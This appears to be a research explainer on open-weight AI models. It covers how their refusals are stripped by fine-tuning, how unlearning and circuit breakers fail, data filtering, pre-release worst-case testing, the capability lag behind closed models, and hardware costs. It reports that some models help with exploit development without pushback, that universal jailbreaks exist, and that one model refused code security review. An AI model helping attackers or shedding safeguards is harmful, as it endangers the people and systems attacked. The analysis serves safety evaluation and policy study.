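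In CAISI's biology tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. It tested the American models with the classifiers and other system-level safeguards that the public gets, so the comparison shows what users of each model would experience more than which developer is better at training refusals.

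The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. CAISI did record refusals from GLM-5.2, but the harmful purpose was explicit in its 30 questions. SaferAI's results look more like those from the exploit tasks, where the model could judge only the task itself.

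Other developers' models behave similarly. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, the 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot AI launched on 16 July 2026. According to Forkast, they found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyber exploitation, and that it helped with exploit development and offensive operations "without pushback". Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), appeared before Moonshot published the weights, as planned, on 27 July.

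Closed models have weak refusals too. Far.ai, another nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks when it tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, according to The Next Web. However, the companies hosting those models can patch those jailbreaks.

All of these tests probably understate how easy the open models are to misuse. CAISI describes its results as a lower bound because it did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed. If GLM-5.2 had refused all 30 questions and all ten exploit tasks, that would have been good news for companies that run the model for their customers, and it would have discouraged casual misuse. But CAISI would still have learned almost nothing about what a determined attacker could get from the same file.

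### Training a model to resist tampering

Ordinary refusal training works on the assumption that nobody will change the weights afterwards. Tamper-resistant training gives up that assumption. The developer simulates attacks on the model during training and adjusts the weights until the safeguard survives them. The aim, as Tse and colleagues describe it, is that removing the safeguard should take an effort closer to retraining the model than to a few steps of fine-tuning. (A step is one small update to the weights.)

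The methods available by mid-2025 fell well short of this. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed the published attacks and found that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often far fewer, consistently undid the safeguards. They left one well-known method out of their own experiments because it was expensive and delicate, and because others had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

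Even a method that withstood ten times as much fine-tuning might not help much. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, someone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the computing power, code and expertise to run more, and a few thousand extra steps cost very little. The defence has to make the attack impractical rather than just longer.

The developer is also at a disadvantage because it must prepare for attacks in advance, and it can prepare only for those it thinks of. Someone with the weights can fine-tune them, edit them directly, merge them with another model or shrink them, and can keep trying until something works. Tse and colleagues say that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail against at least one of these attacks. They also warn that the usual durability tests can make a safeguard look stronger than it is.

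Unlearning is a more ambitious approach that tries to erase dangerous knowledge after the model has learned it. If it worked, an attacker would gain little by removing the model's refusals, because the model would no longer have that knowledge. In practice, according to Tse and colleagues, unlearning has tended to obscure the knowledge rather than remove it. Researchers defeated state-of-the-art methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the targeted subject.

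O'Brien and colleagues saw the same weakness in circuit breaking, one of the strongest methods of this general kind. It trains a model to scramble its internal processing when a dangerous subject comes up. While the weights were left unchanged, circuit breaking suppressed hazardous biology about as well as anything else they tried. But the protection quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the models on ordinary text unrelated to biology. That text couldn't have taught the models biology, so they must have had the knowledge all along.

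Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that critics have found these techniques either weak or damaging to useful abilities, but they think it is far too early to give up on them. That is a fair view of the research, but it doesn't help a developer who has to decide this month whether to publish a model.

A few newer ideas don't depend on hiding something inside a file the attacker owns. Some researchers have tried to put selected capabilities into separate modules during pretraining, so that a developer could leave those modules out of the published version. Tse and colleagues report that this has worked only at small scale. They also mention encrypting a model's parameters so that the model runs only after authorised decryption, but nobody has demonstrated this on a frontier model. A model that needs permission to run would also lack much of what people want from open weights.

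### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

The most promising remedy so far is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at the research group EleutherAI and at AISI, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some on unfiltered text. For the others, they first removed biology documents that could be relevant to weapons.

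The first stage of the filter passed any document that contained fewer than two words from a list of suspect terms, which let through more than 90 percent of the collection. A small classifier could then sort the rest into documents to keep and documents to remove. Running it took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had caught, about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training.

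They then tested the models' knowledge of biology that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to assess each possible answer separately, and somewhat better when they could see all the options together, perhaps because they could guess from the wording. Filtering did not visibly lower scores on general tests outside biology.

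The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of scientific text that the filter had removed. This ran for up to 10,000 steps and took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. The filtered models still had far less knowledge of the subject than the unfiltered one. The researchers estimated that filtering was more than ten times as resistant to attack as the best methods that developers apply after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which had defeated circuit breaking, made no difference to the filtered models because they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

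A filtered model could still answer well when the question came with a scientific abstract containing the answer, so one with a search tool or a folder of papers could presumably do the same. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered model blocked this, but combining the supplied text with fine-tuning defeated every defence the researchers tested.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model adds limited help. This is probably true for an expert, but a novice might still gain a good deal from a model that can explain a difficult paper and connect it with others.

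They also acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. They suspect that an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good training material. The harmless research data used in this field and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000, according to their creators, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. That would be a serious obstacle for a lone attacker and a smaller one for a state. If one attacker succeeded and republished the model, others would not have to overcome it.

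The experiment also can't show whether larger models would work out some of what the filter removed. They might, because they are better at reasoning from what they do know. The models in the study were deliberately small and had no training as chatbots, and Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the training data and roughly halved the text it took from several biology datasets. To test the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. With refusals removed from both, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. A filter probably has to be thorough to do any good, which would explain why the two studies differ.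 Halving a dataset leaves the other half to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed almost every document that used the relevant vocabulary.

### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Removing bad material from the training data does not always make a model safer. When other researchers filtered out toxic and generally harmful text, some of their models became easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for removing knowledge than for preventing propensities. A fact about a particular virus is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that never sees them is unlikely to know it. Rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests requires no special information, and a model can pick up such tendencies from almost any text.

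This distinction also matters for attempts to give a model better tendencies during pretraining. *The Open-Weight Problem* describes an experiment in which adding more text about well-behaved AI to the training data cut the rate of misaligned behaviour from 45 to 9 percent. Some of the effect survived ordinary post-training, and the explainer expresses hope that it may therefore be harder to remove. But the experiment tested how a model behaves of its own accord, not whether it obeys a malicious owner. Ordinary post-training is also a much weaker test than a deliberate attempt to remove the effect.

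Hacking requires both some specialised knowledge and general skill. A developer could try to filter out the specialised knowledge, such as how particular attacks have worked. But much of the skill consists of reading code, understanding why it fails, using a terminal and persisting with a long task. A model learns these things from ordinary programming, and developers want their models to be as good at programming as possible. The Amazon researchers' experience with Fable 5 shows how close hacking is to ordinary programming, since the model would not review code for security flaws but was willing to fix them.

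OpenAI's tests support the same conclusion. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, and its score on professional-level puzzles rose so little that the gain could have been chance. The model mostly failed for reasons unrelated to security. It managed its time badly, misused its tools and dropped promising approaches too early. If these were the obstacles, a later model that is better at long tasks should also be better at hacking, even if its developer removed every document about hacking from the training data.

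A biology filter makes a developer's model much less limited by comparison. A model that has never read about dangerous pathogens can still write software and summarise contracts, and most customers will never notice the gap. Virologists and vaccine researchers will notice it, and a crude word list will also remove plenty of harmless biology. O'Brien and colleagues accepted this loss in their experiment and chose to filter too much rather than too little, though they expect that better classifiers could reduce the amount of harmless text removed.

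### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that can't rely on its safeguards staying in place can still test what the model does without them. OpenAI did this before publishing gpt-oss-120b, as Wallace and colleagues describe. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, a computing budget in the millions of dollars and the ability to collect specialised data, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then took that attacker's role and used OpenAI's own training methods to make the model as capable as they could in biology and hacking.

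The altered model improved substantially in biology. It still scored below o3, an older closed OpenAI model, on all but one in-house test, where it led by one point. On further tests that the nonprofit SecureBio helped run, the altered model roughly matched o3 on average and beat the open-weight DeepSeek R1 by about three to five points. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of its "High" risk level, and this helped it decide to publish.

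The hacking results were weaker still. On simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any exercise without hints. Removing refusals could not help, because the original gpt-oss had never refused any of the hacking tests. Gpt-oss would need an estimated 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker using a private machine to search public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network could not.

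This kind of test is much more informative than counting refusals, but it can miss things. Wallace and colleagues had limited training data, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and they gave the model only simple tools. They also did not try adding back the biology documents that had been filtered out. On the other hand, they compared their altered model with unaltered rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look like a larger advance than it was.

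A harder problem is that the test's result can go out of date. The test measured what a skilled team could get out of the weights in the summer of 2025. The weights do not change, but attackers' methods and tools improve, so a model judged safe to publish one year may be more useful to an attacker the next. OpenAI can repeat the test on gpt-oss to reassess the risk, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

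A reassuring test result also applies only to the kind of attacker the testers had in mind. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that developers often leave this assumption vague, which makes their results hard to interpret or compare. OpenAI was more explicit than most about the money and skills it assumed an attacker would have. But Zhang also quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who warned Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

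Developers are also not required to run such tests or to have their conclusions checked. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI judged its own model by its own framework, without outside oversight. They add that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability with no comparable evaluation. Any one developer then has less reason to hold back, since an attacker can use whichever model is available. OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss added little to what other open models could already do is also less reassuring, because every developer can say the same while open models as a whole become more capable. Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger, and expected that even small open models might reach the "High" level if progress continued at a similar pace.

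By August 2026 at least one Chinese developer was being more cautious. Z.AI warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.AI later wrote a framework with Concordia AI that lists worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning as a necessary step before open release. Two weeks is long enough to discover that a model is too dangerous to publish but too short to repeat the pretraining with different data, so any safeguards that Z.AI added to the weights in that time were probably the kind that a downloader can remove.

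## How far open-weight models trail the closed frontier

Since anyone can strip the refusals from a published model, the main limit on its misuse is how capable it is. The best open-weight models have so far been less capable than the best closed ones. Researchers usually express the difference as a capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates from 2026 mostly fall between three and eight months, and they vary because testers use different tasks and different rules for what counts as a match. Even a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability.

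### Matching scores and subtracting dates

To measure the lag, a tester gives an open model a set of tasks, finds the earliest closed model that did at least as well, and subtracts one release date from the other. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several difficult benchmarks. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 had reached that level. The lag doesn't measure how far closed models have advanced since the matching model's release. By June 2026, the best closed model on the index, Fable 5, scored 60.

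The measured gap depends partly on which dates are used. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model, so a gap measured to the launch date is 11 days too short for anyone who needed a private copy. A closed developer may also keep a model to itself for months, or offer it only to chosen partners. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, leaves out models with too few public test results. It warns that this may make the gap look smaller than it is, because the leading closed developers do not always release their best models.

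The choice of tasks usually matters more. If the tasks are too easy, every recent model scores close to 100 percent and the lag seems to vanish. If they are too hard, older models all score close to zero and their ranking is mostly noise. yaroslavvb acknowledges this problem for models from 2023.

### How AISI measured hacking ability

AISI's July 2026 estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag combines results from two kinds of test. In the first, models attempted 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill such as finding a vulnerability, working out what a compiled program does, attacking a website or breaking weak cryptography. AISI graded 18 tasks as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years in the field, 19 for someone with three to ten years, and eight for experts with more than ten years. Each model had five attempts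 at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

GLM-5.2 did about as well on these tasks as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark uses the same results to place V4-Pro somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. That would make its lag more than five months, since GPT-5 came out in August 2025.

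The second test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI ran it ten times for most models, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run, and averaged the number of steps completed. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. Overall it completed about as many steps as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro completed fewer steps than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking when it was new. V4-Pro's lag on this test was therefore longer than seven months, and the published range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

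AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. It also can't tell from a stalled run whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The difference matters to an attacker because better software around the model might help it plan.

In AISI's internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed closed ones by six to ten months. The gap has probably narrowed since then, but the 2026 figure rests on only two open models, and AISI does not claim that the narrowing will continue. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023.

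### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 against the newest closed models

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 shows how large those jumps were. CAISI agreed with AISI that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, and rated its overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI also compared GLM-5.2 with newer closed models. The table gives some of CAISI's scores, out of 100.

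| Benchmark | Skill tested | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Writing exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult puzzles from a hacking course | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported bugs in public code | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
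| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

GLM-5.2 was about level with the closed models on the mathematics test, but its ExploitBench score was well under half of Mythos Preview's. CAISI had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards so that refusals would not lower their scores. An attacker with an ordinary account would get less help from those models than the scores in the table indicate, so the open model would be at a smaller disadvantage for that attacker.

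ExploitBench covers 41 vulnerabilities and gives partial credit for 16 achievements, which range from reaching the flawed code or crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses on the victim's machine. The last of these, known as arbitrary code execution, is the most serious, but a model can score quite well without achieving it.

Kimi K3 did exactly that. In their joint assessment, which they updated on 12 August, UK AISI and CAISI gave it 32 percent on ExploitBench, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. But it achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the most capable closed models achieved it on 20 on average. (CAISI's own report had given GLM-5.2 21.4 percent, so small differences between scores from separate reports probably mean little.)

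K3 did better on AISI's simulated network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven of ten. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, vulnerable and weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it initial access.

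These results are consistent, because Chrome's JavaScript engine is well defended, whereas AISI built its network with a route for the attacker to find. One success in ten might be enough for a criminal with many weak targets. It would be much less useful against a company that monitors its network, because each failed attempt could raise an alarm. The assessment was preliminary. The way K3 was hosted limited which tests the institutes could run, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability relies on ExploitBench alone.

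### Why a short lag can go with a large gap

The lag measures an open model against past closed models, but an attacker or defender may care more about how the open model compares with the best closed model today. The two comparisons give similar results when closed models improve steadily, but can differ widely after a sudden jump in closed models' capabilities.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates the size of the April jump. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to the best scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

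Suppose Opus 4.6 was on the trend line when it came out in February. Mythos Preview came out two months later and was seven months ahead of the trend, which put it about nine months of ordinary progress ahead of Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in June, a lag of only four months, but it was still about nine months of ordinary progress behind Mythos Preview.

The lag should also grow after a jump by a closed model, even if open developers work as fast as before. Until an open model matches Mythos Preview, the best open models can only match closed models from before April, and those get older every month. The lag would shrink again if an open developer made a similar jump, perhaps by training on a closed model's answers.

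The jump was much clearer for writing exploits than for finding vulnerabilities. Companies using Mythos Preview reported many more serious flaws than before, but Anthropic had also given them up to $100 million in credits for the search. The security startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic used to advertise Mythos Preview. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Open models may therefore be closer to the frontier at finding flaws than at exploiting them, although Epoch knew of no good vulnerability-finding benchmark that the best models had not already mastered.

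### From months to task length

*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures hacking ability by the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. For GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6, the best models in the study, this was just over three hours. Among models released since 2024, it has doubled every 5.7 months. The study also estimates that GLM-5, an open model from February 2026, trails the closed frontier by 5.7 months, which means it could handle tasks about half as long as the leading closed models could.

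More generally, if task length doubles every D months and an open model is L months behind, the closed frontier can handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long. Suppose that the length doubles every 4.7 months:

- With a lag of four months, the ratio is 2^(4/4.7), or about 1.8.
- With a lag of seven months, it is 2^(7/4.7), or about 2.8.

If the best closed model could do ten-hour tasks, the open model could do tasks of about three and a half to five and a half hours. With the longer doubling time of 5.7 months, the ratio of closed to open task length falls to between about 1.6 and 2.3.

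The calculation assumes steady growth, but capabilities jumped in April 2026. If GLM-5.2 was nine months of ordinary progress behind Mythos Preview, the ratio was about 3.8, though Epoch's confidence interval for the jump allows a ratio from about two to nine. The calculation also assumes that a lag measured on one kind of task applies to others. AISI's four-month figure comes from success rates on narrow tasks, and a model that matches an older one on those may still fall behind it on a long attack, as GLM-5.2 did after step 11.

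The task length is the length at which a model succeeds half the time, so the model can sometimes complete longer tasks. An attacker who can retry cheaply may accept much worse odds. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

### Do the tests understate open models?

AISI says its tests probably understate open models' abilities slightly, because it didn't look for the prompts, tools and settings that would get the most out of each model, which testers call elicitation. CAISI's scores on its mathematics benchmarks, for example, were 5 to 10 percent lower until it used a prompt from Z.AI that specified the answer format. A criminal group that used one open model every day would probably learn many such tricks.

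Token limits could matter more. A model that reasons at length may reach the limit while still making progress, so its score partly depends on the limit the tester set. In *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, researchers reran the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex, a closed model, had failed, this time with a limit of 10 million tokens. The length of task it could complete half the time rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, a factor of 3.4, compared with 1.8 to 2.8 in the worked example. An attacker who spends heavily on running an open model might therefore do better than one using a stronger closed model on a small budget.

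Closed models also benefit from larger token budgets, so this doesn't show that the estimated lag is too long. To check, AISI ran its full set of 96 narrow tasks with 50 million tokens per task, and each open model still matched the same closed models as before. This largely resolves the objection for narrow tasks, but not for the simulated network, where a model that uses many tokens per step could have used up its budget before reaching the limit of its ability.

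### Estimates of general ability

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag in general ability disagree more than estimates for hacking. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the lag at four months. CAISI had just estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind.

Epoch measures the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than that day's highest-scoring open model. It then averaged the lags. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5 percent of those recalculations. This rule is generous to open models.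 If Epoch had required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would have been six months.

CAISI used a statistical method developed for school examinations, in which each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance of success is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ rises from zero to one and equals one half when ability and difficulty match. CAISI estimated all the abilities and difficulties together from the test results, then rescaled the abilities so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro would complete half the time, GPT-5.5 has a predicted success rate of about 93 percent.

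Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. On the tests that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI added tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including two whose questions are not public. V4 Pro scored 44 percent on PortBench and 46 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, while GPT-5.5 scored 78 and 79 percent. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

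Developers can train for public benchmarks, deliberately or not, and Epoch says open models tend to do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. Clark also suspects that open models are sometimes worse at unfamiliar tasks than their scores suggest, and thinks Moonshot may have tuned K3 to the usual benchmarks. He co-founded Anthropic, which competes with these developers, but private test results support him.

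Private tests can also be unfair to open models. According to the LessWrong analysis, researchers who want to keep their questions secret often use outside companies to run Chinese models, and a poorly configured service can make a model look worse than it is. CAISI avoided this by running V4 Pro on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* doubts CAISI for another reason, arguing that it is part of the US government and probably has a political agenda. The article also points out that the Artificial Analysis index shows a roughly constant gap between American and Chinese models, whereas CAISI's shows a widening one. The suspicion is reasonable, but CAISI had committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it could not drop those on which V4 Pro did well. Its estimate is probably the better guide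 to how a model would handle a new task, while Epoch's is better for following the best open model over time because it doesn't depend on a single release.

CAISI also compares countries, which is slightly different from comparing open and closed models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. It found that open models trailed the frontier by an average of only three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The lag for open models is shorter partly because American companies such as Meta also published weights. By 2026 the leading open models were mostly Chinese, so the two comparisons had become more alike.

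### Measurements since August 2026

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, two months after GLM-5.2. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.AI used the same base model and made every improvement in post-training. A developer can therefore narrow the gap with closed models without repeating pretraining, and a well-equipped outsider with the weights could in principle do the same.

In September Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated a general lag of 4.4 months. It used data from METR, a research nonprofit that measures the length of task a model can complete half the time. Mozilla calculated that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Two fitted curves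 seem weak evidence for that forecast, especially since Mozilla campaigns for open models and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy. AISI's results also suggest that the gap is narrowing, but Epoch's estimate of the average lag grew from three months to four.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, look at practical use instead. They argue that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that drew wide attention in January 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and other multi-step tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

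Epoch published a new estimate of the lag in hacking on 16 October. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's index of hacking benchmarks, performed at a level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Counting back from GLM-5.3's announcement, closed models reached that level in January or February, before the April jump. The lag would then have grown, as one would expect after a jump, but Epoch and AISI use different tests, so their figures can't be combined to show a trend.

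Two weeks later Epoch reported a more practical result. Firefox's developers publish the code for security fixes before users receive the update, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser. The exploits would need only one click from the victim. In July Kimi K3 had not achieved arbitrary code execution on any of the Chrome vulnerabilities in ExploitBench. The targets differ, so the two results don't measure progress between the models, but the Firefox result shows that an open model months behind the frontier can still write working exploits for a major browser.

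On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The shorter lag matters more for security because attackers can choose any open-weight model they can run.

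## What it takes to run a downloaded model, and who controls the hardware

Anyone with enough disk space can download Kimi K3, but very few people own a machine that can run it. To answer at a useful speed, the model needs its weights in the fast memory of specialised processors, called accelerators or GPUs, and that memory costs far more than disk space. The hardware therefore limits who can use the largest open models privately. Nobody can recall the weights after publication, but governments and companies can still control access to the hardware by refusing to sell chips or rent out servers.

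### How much memory a model needs

The memory that a model's weights take up is easy to calculate:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers commonly train models with two bytes per parameter. They or their users can round each parameter to fit in one byte or half a byte. This is called quantisation, and it usually makes the model slightly less accurate. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at half a byte each its weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre accelerator, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need 18 of them. A model with 27 billion parameters needs only 13.5 gigabytes at the same precision and fits on a good gaming card.

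| Parameters | At two bytes each | At half a byte each | 80 GB accelerators needed at half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 18 GB | 4.5 GB | 1 |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | 1 |
| 117 billion | 234 GB | 58.5 GB | 1 |
| 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| 8 trillion | 16,000 GB | 4,000 GB | 50 |

The rule gives the minimum memory a model needs. The weights of gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion parameters, take up about 65 gigabytes rather than the 58.5 given by the rule, because OpenAI stored some of them more precisely. A running model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and the amount grows with the length of the text and the number of people using the model at once. Moonshot advises running Kimi K3, which can take in a million tokens at a time, on 64 or more accelerators, over three times as many as the weights alone would fill.

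People can run a large model on less powerful hardware if they accept a much slower speed. They can keep most of the model in a computer's ordinary memory, or even on disk, and load each part as it is needed. The delay matters little for one short question but a great deal for a long attack. At 100 tokens a second, a home machine would need more than eleven days to process the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed for each run of its simulated network attack.

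### Lambert's argument from cost

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks these costs will keep the largest open models away from most attackers. In April 2026, the week Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, he responded in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* to commentators who feared that an open model of similar ability would arrive before anyone had secured the world's software. Lambert argued that an attacker would need the hardware to run such a model as well as its weights.

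Anthropic has not published the size of Mythos Preview, so Lambert guessed. He put the leading closed models of the time at three to five trillion parameters and thought Mythos Preview might be about twice as large. He estimated that running a model with eight trillion parameters would take around 100 H100s and cost about $10,000 a day, and that it might still be very slow. He concluded that an open release would not be "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet", though the best attackers would get better tools.

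Lambert warns readers not to treat these figures as ground truth, but they are consistent with the memory rule. At one byte per parameter, eight trillion parameters fill 100 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each. His price comes to a little over $4 per accelerator per hour. At that rate, running Kimi K3 on 64 accelerators would cost about $6,400 a day, and running gpt-oss-120b, which needs only one, about $100.

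Those sums would stop most hobbyists, but not an intelligence service or a criminal group that expects a large ransom from a single victim. Lambert acknowledges that many actors could still afford the hardware, though far fewer than could download the file. His argument is therefore about how many attackers would gain the capability, which is little reassurance to an organisation that the best-funded attackers already target.

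### Renting and shrinking

The cost falls sharply for attackers who don't need a whole machine. Companies that host open-weight models share the hardware among many customers and charge by the token. AISI estimated that one run of the simulated network attack with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so Lambert's $10,000 would pay for more than 200 runs.

AISI also compared prices on narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other companies' services, so a user's actual costs may differ, but they would have to be many times higher before money became the main obstacle. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of its ten attempts at the simulated attack, and ten attempts would cost about $850 even at Opus's price of about $85 a run.

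An attacker who pays these prices is using someone else's service, so the host can see the requests and close the account. To avoid this, the attacker can rent accelerators and load an altered copy of the model onto them. The cloud company then knows who is paying and how hard the machines are working, but it doesn't normally inspect what the customer's software is doing. The attacker needs the machines only for as long as the attack lasts. At the hourly rate implied by Lambert's estimate, 64 accelerators would cost about $1,600 for six hours.

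Models that fit on cheap hardware are also improving. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models able to run on a single top-end gaming card matched the general ability of frontier models from six to twelve months earlier. The lag is probably longer for hacking, because GLM-5.3, the best open model of any size on Epoch's hacking index, was itself six to seven months behind. Small models may also fall further behind on long attacks than on short test questions.

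Lambert's argument is therefore strongest in the first months after a very large model appears, when using it without supervision requires buying or renting a lot of hardware. Later, a smaller model may be able to do the same work on one card. He made a similar point about closed models, calling the delay before open developers reproduce a capability "a total blessing". The cost of hardware adds some further delay for attackers with little money.

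### What hosts can check

Using a host is much cheaper than owning the hardware, so many users of open-weight models rely on one. OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests to companies running many different models. In mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61 percent of its tokens, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. That figure covers only one service and includes any closed Chinese models it offers, but it does show that a lot of traffic to these models passes through companies that could check it.

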